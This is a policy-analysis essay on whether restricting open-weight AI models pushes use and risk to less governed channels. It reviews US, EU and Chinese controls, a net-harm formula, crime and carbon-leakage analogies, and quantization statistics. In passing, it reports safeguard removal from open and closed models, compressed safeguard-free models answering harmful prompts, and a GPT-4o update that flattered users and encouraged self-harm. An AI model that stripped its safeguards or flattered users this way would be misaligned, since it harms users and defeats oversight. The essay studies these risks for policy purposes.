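# Restricting open-weight AI models: the evidence on whether use and risk move to less governed channels

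## Open-weight models, the restrictions on them, and the displacement claim

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights other people can download, so that they can run and modify the model themselves. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and a computer with enough memory can use the model without further involvement from the company that trained it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. Users send requests through an application programming interface (API) to servers that the developer or a partner runs, and they receive only the answers. An open-weight model is not necessarily open-source. Shivam (2026) points out in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that a developer can publish weights but withhold the training data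 or limit what others may do with the model.

Quantization stores each of a model's parameters in fewer bits, so the model needs less memory but usually loses some quality. It lets ordinary computers run models built for data centres. Some accounts on public repositories, called redistributors here, quantize other people's models and publish the smaller copies.

The case for restricting open-weight models rests on what their developers can no longer do after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares them with closed models, whose developers can check who their customers are, watch for misuse, enforce a usage policy and filter out harmful requests or answers. Someone who has downloaded a model can leave the filters off and train the model further to change its behaviour. Thousands of safeguard-free text models,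 altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests, are already in circulation. The literature often calls them "uncensored".

Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored an earlier version. It can't do this for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months, and infer that these models could soon cross the capability thresholds that developers of closed models already report approaching. They also list benefits of open weights, including independent safety research on near-frontier models such as DeepSeek's R1.

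### Who can observe or stop the use of a model

Oversight depends on whose computer runs the model and who stands between that computer and the user.

| Channel | Who can observe the use | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | The developer | The developer, by refusing a request, closing an account or withdrawing the model |
| Third-party host running an open-weight model | The host; the developer learns only what the host passes on | The host, for its own customers |
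| Private machine | The user, and whoever administers the machine | Nobody at a distance, once the copy is on the disk |
| API served from another country | The foreign provider, and any authority that can compel it | The foreign provider; the user's own government only by blocking the connection or the payment |
| Unofficial reseller (shadow API) | The reseller; the developer, if the reseller really forwards the requests, sees the reseller's account and not the user | The reseller, or a developer that identifies the account |

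A shadow API is an unofficial paid service that claims to resell access to a named model, including in places where the model's developer does not offer it. Routing platforms such as OpenRouter, which pass software developers' requests to many models through one API, add another party that can see traffic and refuse customers. The table lists powers that may go unused. For example, a host that can read its customers' requests may choose to keep no record of them.

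Describing AI use as "unmonitored" also requires specifying who isn't monitoring it. Employers can't see shadow AI, the use of AI tools at work without their approval or knowledge, but if the tool is a well-known chatbot, its developer sees every request.

### What the restrictions act on

Policies described as restricting AI models apply at different points. Some stop the release of weights. Alibaba chose to do this in November 2026, when it unveiled the latest edition of its flagship Qwen model without them, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. They report that the decision came after a Chinese proposal for export controls, but this timing does not establish that the proposal caused it.

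A repository can limit hosting and downloads of a model. In June 2022, Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from an internet forum. It could not control the copies people had already downloaded.

Governments can also restrict the use of models from a given country. In February 2025, Australia ordered its government bodies to remove the products of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, from their systems and devices. The order did not apply to private citizens or firms. In the United States, some experts have called for rules on the use of Chinese models more generally.

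Export controls restrict the transfer of weights across a border. The United States issued such a control in January 2025 and formally removed it in November 2026. China published a draft control in October 2026 and had not finalized it as of 20 November.

Governments can also restrict access to closed models. In June 2026 the US government ordered that foreign nationals be denied access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. The government has since lifted the controls on Fable, while Anthropic was still limiting Mythos Preview to selected organisations in November. The order did not apply to downloadable models, but it is relevant to them because open-weight models are one alternative for users who lose access to closed ones.

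### The US control on weights

The US government was initially cautious about restricting open models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, concluded in its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence and be ready to act on it.

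Six months later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the same department's export-control agency, issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned advanced chips, but it also created a new export classification, ECCN 4E091, which its Federal Register abstract describes as covering the weights of certain advanced closed-weight dual-use models. The threshold was 10^26 computational operations in training, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. A provision on weights produced abroad expressly included fine-tuned or quantized versions, according to the text archived in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). A smaller copy of a controlled model would therefore have remained controlled.

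Published weights lay outside the control, because US export regulations do not cover published technology at all. The National Law Review describes two further consequences:

- A model that somebody built on top of an open-weight model came under control only if the extra training was very large: more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or more than 25% of the operations behind the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher.
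- A closed model escaped control if its training had used fewer operations than that of the most advanced published model. Had someone published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models below that figure would have dropped out of the rule.

This floating threshold accounted for substitution. Blocking the export of a closed model achieves little when a foreign buyer can download a comparable open one, so the rule allowed its scope to shrink as open models advanced. But training compute only roughly indicates what a model can do, so the models the rule controlled would have only loosely matched those with no open equivalent.

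There is no data on how the control would have worked or whether it would have caused displacement. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule remained in the regulations, and according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters were unsure which parts still applied. BIS formally rescinded most of the rule, including ECCN 4E091, on 19 November 2026.

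The rule that replaced it does rest on a concern about displacement, but of hardware use. BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres, anywhere in the world, that provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that BIS wants to stop companies that cannot buy the chips from renting time on them in a third country. A data centre has an owner who can check customers and apply for a licence, whereas nobody fills that role for a file of weights on a private disk.

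### The European thresholds

The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models but does not forbid anyone to publish weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes two training-compute thresholds that help determine which duties apply. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines take 10^23 floating-point operations, combined with the ability to generate language or to turn text into images or video, as an indication that a model is general-purpose. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities and poses systemic risk, though the provider can contest this.

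The Act places fewer duties on open models below the higher threshold. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights, its architecture and information on its use, need not draw up the technical documentation that the Act otherwise requires for regulators and for firms building on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The exemption ends once the model counts as posing systemic risk, so the biggest open releases can carry the full set of duties. This already matters in practice, because Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese models with the most training compute used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, which is above that threshold.

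Gomes objects that such thresholds miss the models he expects to cause trouble. Small models that run on consumer hardware fall below the systemic-risk threshold. The guidelines treat somebody who modifies a model as a provider only if the modification is significant, and removing safeguards takes negligible computing power. He grants that rules on the finished system and its use may still cover some of these cases. He describes a gap in coverage, which would become displacement if developers or users chose smaller or modified models *because* the Act burdens the large ones. He offers no evidence that they do.

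### China's plan to limit foreign access

In July 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had spent the previous month discussing limits on foreign access to Chinese AI models with leading companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The report, which The Straits Times carried as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, relied on three unnamed people. Two of them said the talks, led by the Ministry of Commerce, covered both closed and more open models, and that any limits might apply only to future models.

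The proposal followed on 16 October. The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of the part on large models. A developer would need a licence to export the weights, key checkpoints, source code or training methods of a model that passes any one of three thresholds:

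- at least 10^26 operations in training, which no released Chinese model was thought to have reached by 20 October;
- at least two trillion parameters, which four Chinese models had;
- "global leading" capability, meaning a place in the world's top ten on measures that include performance, safety and volume of use.

The top-ten test does not specify a ranking body, so its reach is unclear. Accounts also differ on whether the size and ranking tests apply only to models trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could harm national security, the economy or social stability. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the tests as applying to such models, while ChinaTalk treats meeting the thresholds as enough to require a licence. Many fewer models would need a licence under the Straits Times' reading.

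The draft leaves considerable room for openness. It does not cover weights that are already public, and the government has promised streamlined procedures, such as automatic licensing, for exports involving open-source AI. Foreigners could also keep using a covered model through an API, a website or an app, although deploying it on servers abroad would count as an export. A foreign user who now downloads the best Chinese models might in future have to rent access from their makers, so the draft would push use *towards* a channel that a Chinese company can observe.

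With immediate effect, and until the revised catalogue comes into force, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies beforehand. It was at first unclear whether posting weights on a public site counts as a transfer, although ChinaTalk noticed that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract. *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) reports that on 22 October an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. This suggests that the authorities consider open release subject to registration and are willing to allow it.

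Comments closed on 15 November. Five days later, the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described the catalogue as a proposal and the scope of the registration duty as unsettled. According to ChinaTalk, companies have a reason to rush out large models before the rule is final, because weights that are already public are exempt. The delay could therefore temporarily increase the supply of the models the rule is meant to restrict.

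### The displacement claim

Risk displacement occurs when a restriction moves risky activity to another channel instead of ending it. Those who expect this from limits on open-weight models argue that people will still want a capable model when the official route closes, so they will turn to quantized copies on their own machines, models served from another country (cross-border API substitution) or shadow APIs. On this view, much of the risk remains and is harder to monitor, because fewer responsible parties can see what people do in those channels or intervene. Gomes makes the most explicit version of the argument, which applies to restriction "without governed alternatives". He thinks that if a government paired the restriction with monitored and subsidised cloud access, more of the activity would stay where auditors can reach it, though people determined to avoid oversight would still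 leave.

Gomes says that the period since the US chip controls of 2022 provides empirical support for this pattern, but his examples show how hard such support is to find. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia processors between October 2024 and May 2025. This is good evidence that people evade controls on scarce, expensive hardware, but it leaves open how they respond to controls on model files. He also cites the more than two million public models on Hugging Face by 2025, but that number grew while almost all of those models were free to download, so it doesn't show how people respond to restrictions. Finally, he cites a Gartner survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This survey does concern a prohibition, but it doesn't measure how many employees obeyed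 it.

### Why growth in a channel is not enough

Each case lacks the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the restriction. In an invented example, a government closes a service with 1,000 users, and over the next month 600 people start running models on their own machines. If 500 of them would have started anyway, the closure accounts for 100. If all 100 came from the closed service, the displacement rate (the share of the restricted use that continues through another channel) is 10%. Attributing all the growth to the closure would put the rate at 60%.

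Private use of open models can grow for many reasons other than restrictions. Gomes himself reports that the cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, and that the Qwen3.5 models of February 2026 came with official instructions and quantized versions for local use. The number of quantized models may be rising only because developers and hobbyists are making good models cheaper to run. Conversely, if a restriction pushes people into a channel that is shrinking for other reasons, the channel's total use will not show that they moved there.

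Even when a restriction makes people switch channels, the loss of oversight depends on where they started. Someone who leaves a developer's API for a model on a private machine escapes identity checks, filters and the threat of a closed account. Someone who leaves a third-party host escapes whatever checks that host carried out. But nobody was monitoring a person who ran an official download at home, so no monitoring is lost if the official page disappears and that person finds a redistributor's quantized copy. The smaller losses are the official download count, the developer's documentation and some assurance that nobody has tampered with the file. If the same person instead subscribes to a foreign API, a company can observe use that nobody could observe before, even if it is not a company the person's own government would have chosen.

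The effect of a restriction also depends on whether it comes before or after release. Withdrawing a published model leaves existing copies in use, and Casper and colleagues see no reliable way to stop people running or sharing them. If a developer withholds a model before release, no copies circulate unless the weights are stolen, and people who wanted it must use an older model or another developer's. Whether this reduces total risk, and by how much, depends on how good the substitute is and how many people give up. Results from blocked chatbots and suspended closed models apply only partly to open weights, because their users had a developer's oversight to lose, unlike people running downloaded models.

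## When a restriction lowers total risk and when it raises it

Gomes starts his argument from a shortage of computing power. Few countries can train or host an advanced model. He cites a count that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors that AI needs. Organisations elsewhere usually either run a small model on ordinary servers or send their data to a foreign provider's API, and open weights make the local option possible. If a government restricts them severely and puts nothing in their place, he expects three consequences:

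- more shadow AI, as people turn to informal channels;
- deeper dependence on foreign cloud companies;
- a move of demand to providers outside Western rules.

He infers that activity will move from places where somebody can partly audit it to places with minimal oversight. Only some of these consequences support that inference. An organisation that stops running a model on its own server and rents one from a large American cloud company loses control over its data, but it also gains a supplier that can observe misuse. This reduces national autonomy but need not increase misuse. Migration to non-Western providers reduces oversight only if those providers watch their customers less closely than anyone did in the previous channel.

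Gomes also argues that restricting weights misses the technical problem. Researchers have removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through its developer's fine-tuning service for less than the price of a cup of coffee, so keeping weights private doesn't make a model safe. But a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect a customer's training examples, test the resulting model and close the account. A developer can do none of this once someone has downloaded the model.

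He considers three policies: restriction alone; restriction with monitored, subsidised cloud access; and open weights with verification built into the chips that run them. He prefers the third, but he doesn't estimate a displacement rate for any of them, so his ranking rests on argument.

Gomes's conclusion nevertheless refers to "empirical indicators of risk displacement from quantized model proliferation and cross-border API substitution". As evidence that quantized models are proliferating, the body of the paper offers only the count of public models and the existence of software that runs quantized copies on home computers. It gives no figures on customers replacing one country's API with another's. None of his evidence, including the smuggling case and the workplace survey, compares use before and after a restriction on open weights. He had little evidence to draw on, because the US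 government had never enforced its control on weights when he wrote in April 2026.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* makes a narrower claim than its title suggests. It says that access limits, licences and export controls can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities or specific threats, and only that displacement "may" offset the gain. The remaining dispute is over how much use moves to less governed channels and how much more dangerous it becomes there.

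### The net-harm condition

Suppose people use a model N times a year and each use causes an expected harm of h0. A restriction then closes that channel. A share d of the use, the displacement rate, continues elsewhere with an expected harm of h1 per use. Total harm was N × h0 and becomes d × N × h1, so it falls only if

d × h1 < h0.

Suppose 10,000 uses cause 1 harm per 1,000, or 10 harms in all. At a displacement rate of 60%, a restriction moves 6,000 of those uses to a new channel and stops the other 4,000. If uses in the new channel cause 1.5 harms per 1,000, the total falls to 9. If they cause 2 per 1,000, it rises to 12. The total is unchanged at about 1.67 harms per 1,000.

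A restriction therefore raises total harm only when enough people move to the new channel and that channel is sufficiently more dangerous. At a displacement rate of 10%, harm per use would have to rise more than tenfold. If the new channel is no more dangerous than the old one, total harm cannot rise unless the displacement rate exceeds 100%, which could happen if publicity about a ban brought in people who had never used the restricted model.

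Like the loss of oversight, h1 depends on where users start. It may be well above h0 for a chatbot user who moves to a private machine. For someone who already ran an official download at home, h1 depends more on the replacement model. An older or more heavily quantized replacement may be less capable, which could bring h1 below h0. But h1 could still exceed h0 if the replacement lacks safeguards that the user would have left in place on the official version.

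The condition covers only harm. Some of the 4,000 uses that stop in the example would have been useful, and a government would also have to weigh their loss.

### Casual and determined users

A single displacement rate can mislead because the users who move to less governed channels may cause most of the harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, but highly motivated malicious actors are a concern. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments could regulate AI models in operation, notes that a national regulator can require identity checks, output filters and limits on the number of requests, and that cooperative companies in its territory will comply, but a determined actor can run the model elsewhere.

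Suppose casual users account for 9,000 of the 10,000 uses and determined users for 1,000. After the restriction, 20% of casual use (1,800 uses) and 90% of determined use (900 uses) continue, so the overall displacement rate is only 27%. The table shows how much of the original harm of 10 remains, depending on which group caused it.

| Who caused the original 10 harms | Harm per use unchanged | 25% higher in the new channel | Doubled in the new channel |
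|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users 1, determined users 9 | 8.3 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Casual users 7, determined users 3 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 8.2 |

When determined users cause most of the harm, the restriction ends 73% of use but only 17% of harm, so a modest increase in danger per remaining use cancels the benefit. The condition still holds, but h1 must be the average harm among the uses that continue. In the first row, that average is already triple the original before anyone's behaviour changes. Applying the overall rate of 27% to the original average would lead to the wrong conclusion that harm per use could more than triple before the restriction backfired.

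The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the effect of a restriction depends on the type of harm. A restriction can do more to reduce abuse that many people commit on impulse, such as making sexual images of acquaintances, than to stop a small group planning a serious attack. Losing access to a capable model could still hinder that group if no substitute is good enough.

### Lost visibility as a separate cost

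Some of the value of monitoring is already in h1. If a provider would have closed an abuser's account, the harm that follows when it can't do so counts as harm in the new channel. Monitoring also produces information that protects other people: a provider can learn about a new kind of fraud from one customer, improve its filters and warn others. If V stands for the value of the information lost, measured in the same units as harm, the condition becomes

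d × N × h1 + V < N × h0.

In the example where harm falls from 10 to 9, the restriction is worthwhile only if the lost information is worth less than one harm. Including the same prevented abuse in both h1 and V would count it twice.

V is probably small for most private use of open-weight models, because nobody monitors that use centrally. Casper and colleagues write that the models are often modified and redistributed many times, sometimes in several countries, and that their spread and effects are hard to track. A restriction that removes them from public repositories would mainly deprive researchers of download counts and the public record of who modified what. If it also closed hosted versions, it would end whatever monitoring the hosts did.

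Lost visibility also makes a restriction harder to evaluate. Suppose an overseer could detect 8 of the original 10 harms but only 3 of the 12 that occur after the restriction. Reported harm would fall by more than half even though actual harm rose by a fifth.

### What happened with crime and carbon emissions

Criminologists have tested the same objection for decades, because critics often predict that crime will move (displacement) when the police or a property owner makes it harder in one place. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which changes the setting of a crime, for example with better locks or lighting. The evaluations contained 574 separate checks for side effects. Displacement appeared in 26% of them, and the opposite effect, a fall in crime beyond the measure's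 target (diffusion of benefits), appeared in 27%.

The 26% is the share of checks that found signs of displacement, so it doesn't measure how much crime moved. The 13 studies that allowed an estimate of the overall effect are a better guide. In those studies, where crime moved to nearby places, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction the project had achieved. In the terms above, d × h1 was usually below h0.

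Moving to a different AI channel is more like an offender changing method than changing place. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guidance for police, breaks the review's results down by type. Only 49 of the checks were for changes of method, and displacement appeared in 11 of them (22%). Of the 272 checks for changes of place, 62 (23%) showed displacement and another 100 showed diffusion of benefits. The Center cautions that the percentages are only a general guide, because the reviewers recorded evidence "consistent with" each effect.

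Other studies support the same conclusion, including a 2006 controlled trial designed to look for displacement. But the support is uneven. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades research reviews, assigns low confidence to *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011), a meta-analysis of policing concentrated in particular places.

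These findings are evidence that displacement isn't always complete. They don't provide an estimate for AI, because a burglar who changes town or technique has to learn something new and accept new risks, while an AI user may only need to download a different model. Diffusion of benefits is also conceivable with open weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed models, so restricting an open model could also make some closed ones safer.

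Climate economists measure displacement more directly. When one region puts a price on carbon, production may move to regions that do not, and the leakage rate is the increase in emissions elsewhere divided by the reduction at home. In the notation above, the leakage rate is d × h1 ÷ h0, so a restriction lowers total harm only if leakage is below 100%. The two versions of the first worked example have leakage rates of 90% and 120%.

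*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews studies of schemes that cap emissions and let companies trade permits. Across 25 modelling studies, the estimated leakage rate ranged from −8.25% to 90%, with a mean of 27.27%. A negative rate means that emissions also fell elsewhere, for instance because cleaner technology spread. An earlier meta-analysis by Branger and Quirion, which covered carbon policies more broadly, found a typical range of 5% to 25% and a mean of 14%. Most modelled policies therefore still reduce total emissions by a wide margin. A possible exception is replacing coal with gas. One modelling study of this, discussed by Chen and colleagues, estimates leakage at 42% but suggests that the total could exceed 100% after including increased American coal exports and greater global gas production.

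Observed data differ from the models' results. Chen and colleagues pooled three studies of international trade and found no statistically significant effect, but four studies of investment found a significant shift towards places outside the schemes. Investment moved under China's pilot schemes even though the carbon price averaged only about $5 a tonne. Generous free permits, which shielded vulnerable European industries during most of the years studied, may partly explain the trade result.

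A similar gap between quick and slow responses could appear in AI. A study that counts users for only a month after a restriction would miss a developer that later starts its next project in another country.

In the models, leakage also depends on how many countries take part. Chen and colleagues estimate that the leakage rate is about 4.7 percentage points lower for every additional 10 percentage points of global emissions that a scheme covers. In one model they cite, leakage through lost competitiveness falls from 28% to 3% when China takes part alongside the EU. By analogy, an American limit on open weights would displace less use if China also limited its releases, because the best foreign substitutes would be harder to obtain.

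However, the number of users who move is a much weaker measure of AI risk than the tonnage of displaced emissions is of climate risk. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory emits it, while uses of an AI model range from harmless to disastrous.

### The encryption export controls of the 1990s

In the 1990s the US government tried to limit exports of strong encryption. Gomes treats this as a precedent and, citing Kehl and colleagues, says the attempt failed because code is easy to copy. He says controls on physical equipment, by contrast, have worked reasonably well where officials can trace the goods. Because model weights are files, he thinks they are more like encryption software than equipment such as centrifuges.

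The comparison with encryption is good evidence that a government will struggle to recall or contain a file once it is public, but weaker evidence on whether a government can limit what becomes public. A competent programmer could write strong encryption from a published description, while training a leading AI model takes so much specialised computing power that only a limited number of organisations can do it, and each decides whether to release the weights. Running the largest models also requires expensive hardware, whereas encryption ran on ordinary computers. Quantization narrows that difference.

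A control can fail to contain something without making it more dangerous. If every foreign user obtains the same software anyway, d is 100% and h1 equals h0, so the restriction leaves total harm unchanged. The encryption precedent supports predicting high displacement for published weights, but to show that the restriction *raised* risk, Gomes would also need evidence that the substitutes were more harmful. He offers none from the encryption case, where the controlled product protected many of the people who obtained it.

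### Formal models of rules that backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes another way a safety rule can reduce safety, without anyone moving to another channel. It models two companies, a developer that makes a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. A regulator announces a minimum safety level for one or both. The companies then agree how to split the revenue, the developer chooses how much safety to build in, and the specialist adds more or drops out. In the simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to the safety of the finished product, and each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

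Suppose the revenue and cost coefficients are 1 and the companies split the revenue evenly. Without a rule, each company adds 0.25 and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. The developer receives 0.25, pays 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875. If the regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach 0.49, the developer can add nothing and rely on the specialist to comply, which lowers safety to 0.49. The specialist still makes a tiny profit, since it receives 0.245 and pays 0.2401, while the developer keeps all of its 0.245.

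The drop is small because the required minimum is only just below the level the companies would have chosen freely. With the same figures, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and a minimum of 0.38 would lower it by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak minimum lowers safety. A minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot lower safety in this way.

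Regulating both companies can solve the problem. In the paper's example, the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist a level of 1. This doubles safety compared with no regulation, and both companies earn more. Each was willing to invest more if it could trust the other to do the same, and the rule requires both to do so.

This result applies poorly to weights that a developer gives away. That developer gets no share of the specialist's revenue, so in the model it has no financial reason to invest in safety with or without a rule, and the proof does not hold. The result fits better when the developer of an open-weight model also earns money from the businesses that adapt it, for example through licences. Every company in the model also either obeys the rule or leaves the market, so the result does not cover companies that carry on illegally, which is the behaviour at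 the centre of the displacement claim.

Not all models of this supply chain produce the effect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider selling access to several competing firms. The firms pay for accidents such as bad advice to a customer, and the provider earns higher fees if its model causes fewer of them. When the provider invests more in safety, the firms invest less, but the combined level does not fall. In the model, a minimum standard for the provider or for the finished products never reduces safety. Tsoy attributes the different result in Laufer and colleagues to their simplified costs and to their not directly modelling competition and bargaining among the firms.

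Very strict standards have another drawback in Tsoy's model, because they may lead firms to stop using the AI system or the provider to leave the market. The main analysis doesn't include a rival open-weight model that firms could switch to. If it did, some firms would switch instead of giving up AI, and the effect on safety would depend on the rival. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement and excludes catastrophic risks, so the finding that minimum standards do not backfire applies to ordinary commercial errors and not to deliberate misuse.

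*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the reverse policy, a requirement to be open, and focuses on competition from another developer. It measures economic welfare and does not model misuse. An established developer sets a licence fee and decides how much technical information to publish. A business adapts the developer's model for its customers and may switch when a competitor arrives. Experience with the first model makes it cheaper to keep, while published information makes the competitor's model easier to adopt.

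Under some conditions, the established developer charges the business a low fee at first so that it gains experience with the developer's model and stays. Requiring full openness makes switching so attractive that the developer stops trying to keep the business and raises its fee. The business then invests less in adapting the model, and total welfare can fall. This loss can disappear if the business can carry its experience over to the new model.

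Displacement rates may differ between businesses and individuals even if they are equally determined to evade a restriction. A company that has spent a year building evaluations and tools around one open-weight model may be slow to replace it, while someone who only asks occasional questions has little to rebuild.

A substitute can change policy even when nobody uses it. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) simulates two parties that choose AI systems to act for them, and a regulator that sets the market's rules according to the systems available. In some cases, the regulator changes the rules in response to a new system that neither party adopts, and the change benefits one party and harms the other. Across more than 50,000 comparisons, adding systems often raised one party's payoff and lowered the other's. It frequently made outcomes worse when the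 regulator aimed for fairness, and often improved them when it aimed for efficiency.

The abandoned US control on closed weights had a floating threshold that would have allowed something similar. A large open release could have exempted smaller closed models from the control, even if nobody downloaded it.

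## Counts of quantized models in public repositories

Gomes treats the spread of quantized models as one sign that risk is moving to private machines. Quantization matters to his argument because memory limits which models people can run at home. The size of a model's weights in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by 8. A model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 GB at 16 bits, a common format for official releases, which is more than a consumer graphics card holds. At 4 bits it needs 13.5 GB, which fits on a card with 16 or 24 GB.

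| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB | 2 GB |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB | 6.75 GB |
| 304 billion | 608 GB | 304 GB | 152 GB | 76 GB |
| 1.05 trillion | 2,100 GB | 1,050 GB | 525 GB | 262.5 GB |

The largest models remain too big for home computers even after quantization. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters needs about 525 GB at 4 bits per parameter, and one at the two-trillion-parameter threshold in China's draft export control would need 1,000 GB. Most people who lost hosted access to a model of that size would have to use a smaller model or rent a server, whose owner would at least know who was paying.

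These figures are minimums. Many 4-bit formats divide the weights into blocks and store a scaling factor for each block. If 32 weights share one 16-bit factor, each weight takes up 4.5 bits, and the 27-billion-parameter model takes up 15.2 GB. A running model also stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in the conversation. If the model has 60 layers and stores 2,048 16-bit numbers per layer for each token, these results take up about 0.25 MB per token, or 7.9 GB for a conversation of 32,000 tokens. The total is about 23 GB, which nearly fills a 24 GB card.

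Quantization makes files smaller but reduces quality. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number, so the weights are rounded coarsely. The loss is usually modest at 4 bits and grows faster below that, but it varies with the model, the method and the task. Uploaders can limit it by compressing some parts of a model more than others. *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 GGUF*, a repackaged copy of a Chinese model with 304 billion parameters, mixes 2-bit and 4-bit storage. Its uploader compressed the "experts" most, which are blocks that hold almost all of the weights, although only a few of them are used for any one token. The uploader reports that the copy runs on a single Apple computer with 128 GB of memory. Since the weights would take 152 GB at a uniform 4 bits, the mixture must average less than 3.4 bits per parameter. Fitting in memory does not establish how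 well a model works at that precision.

The loss from compression may matter little for harmful requests. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a small sample of compressed models without safeguards. These models answered 68% of harmful prompts, compared with 72% for the models they came from, and AI graders rated the two sets of answers about equally harmful. The test measured willingness to answer more than competence, and a model can comply with a dangerous request but get the answer wrong.

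### The whole quantized supply

Raw counts of models, such as the two million Gomes cites, consist mainly of models that hardly anyone downloaded. Hugging Face hosted about 1.9 million models in mid-2025. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed the platform's download logs from June 2020 to August 2025, excluding models with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 models were less than half of the total but accounted for 97.6% of downloads.

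Longpre and colleagues had annotators examine 2,875 models, each among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week. Quantized models received 1.1% of this group's downloads in 2023, 3.8% in 2024 and 12.2% in 2025. The group accounts for about half of all downloads and leaves out the many copies that few people download, so the share across the whole platform may differ.

Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, one group that repackages other people's models received 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek, the most popular original developer. Three repackaging groups together received more than 22%. These shares don't measure quantization, because repackaging can also mean converting a file to another format at the same precision.

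Quantized copies usually have no derivatives of their own. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced which models on Hugging Face were derived from which others. In one example, IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 derivatives. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, of which 13 were quantized copies, and none of the 13 had derivatives. People make quantized copies to run them, while those who want to change a model's behaviour tend to start from a fine-tuned version. An original model's descriptive page is on average about twice as long as that of a model derived from it.

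Much of the demand for open models would exist without quantization, because people could still run small models privately. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 leading open language models and finds that those with fewer than 10 billion parameters receive about three quarters of downloads. Many of these fit on a good home computer at 16 bits. In Longpre and colleagues' data, which also include image models and classifiers, half of the downloads in 2025 were of models with 406 million parameters or fewer, which need less than 1 GB of memory. Quantization matters most for larger models and for people with weaker machines.

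### Where the models come from

Estimates of national shares differ widely.

| Count | Period and models covered | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Models created August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| The Decoder | 2025 downloads of models less than a year old | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Hugging Face | Year to spring 2026 | 41% | – |
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 leading language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |

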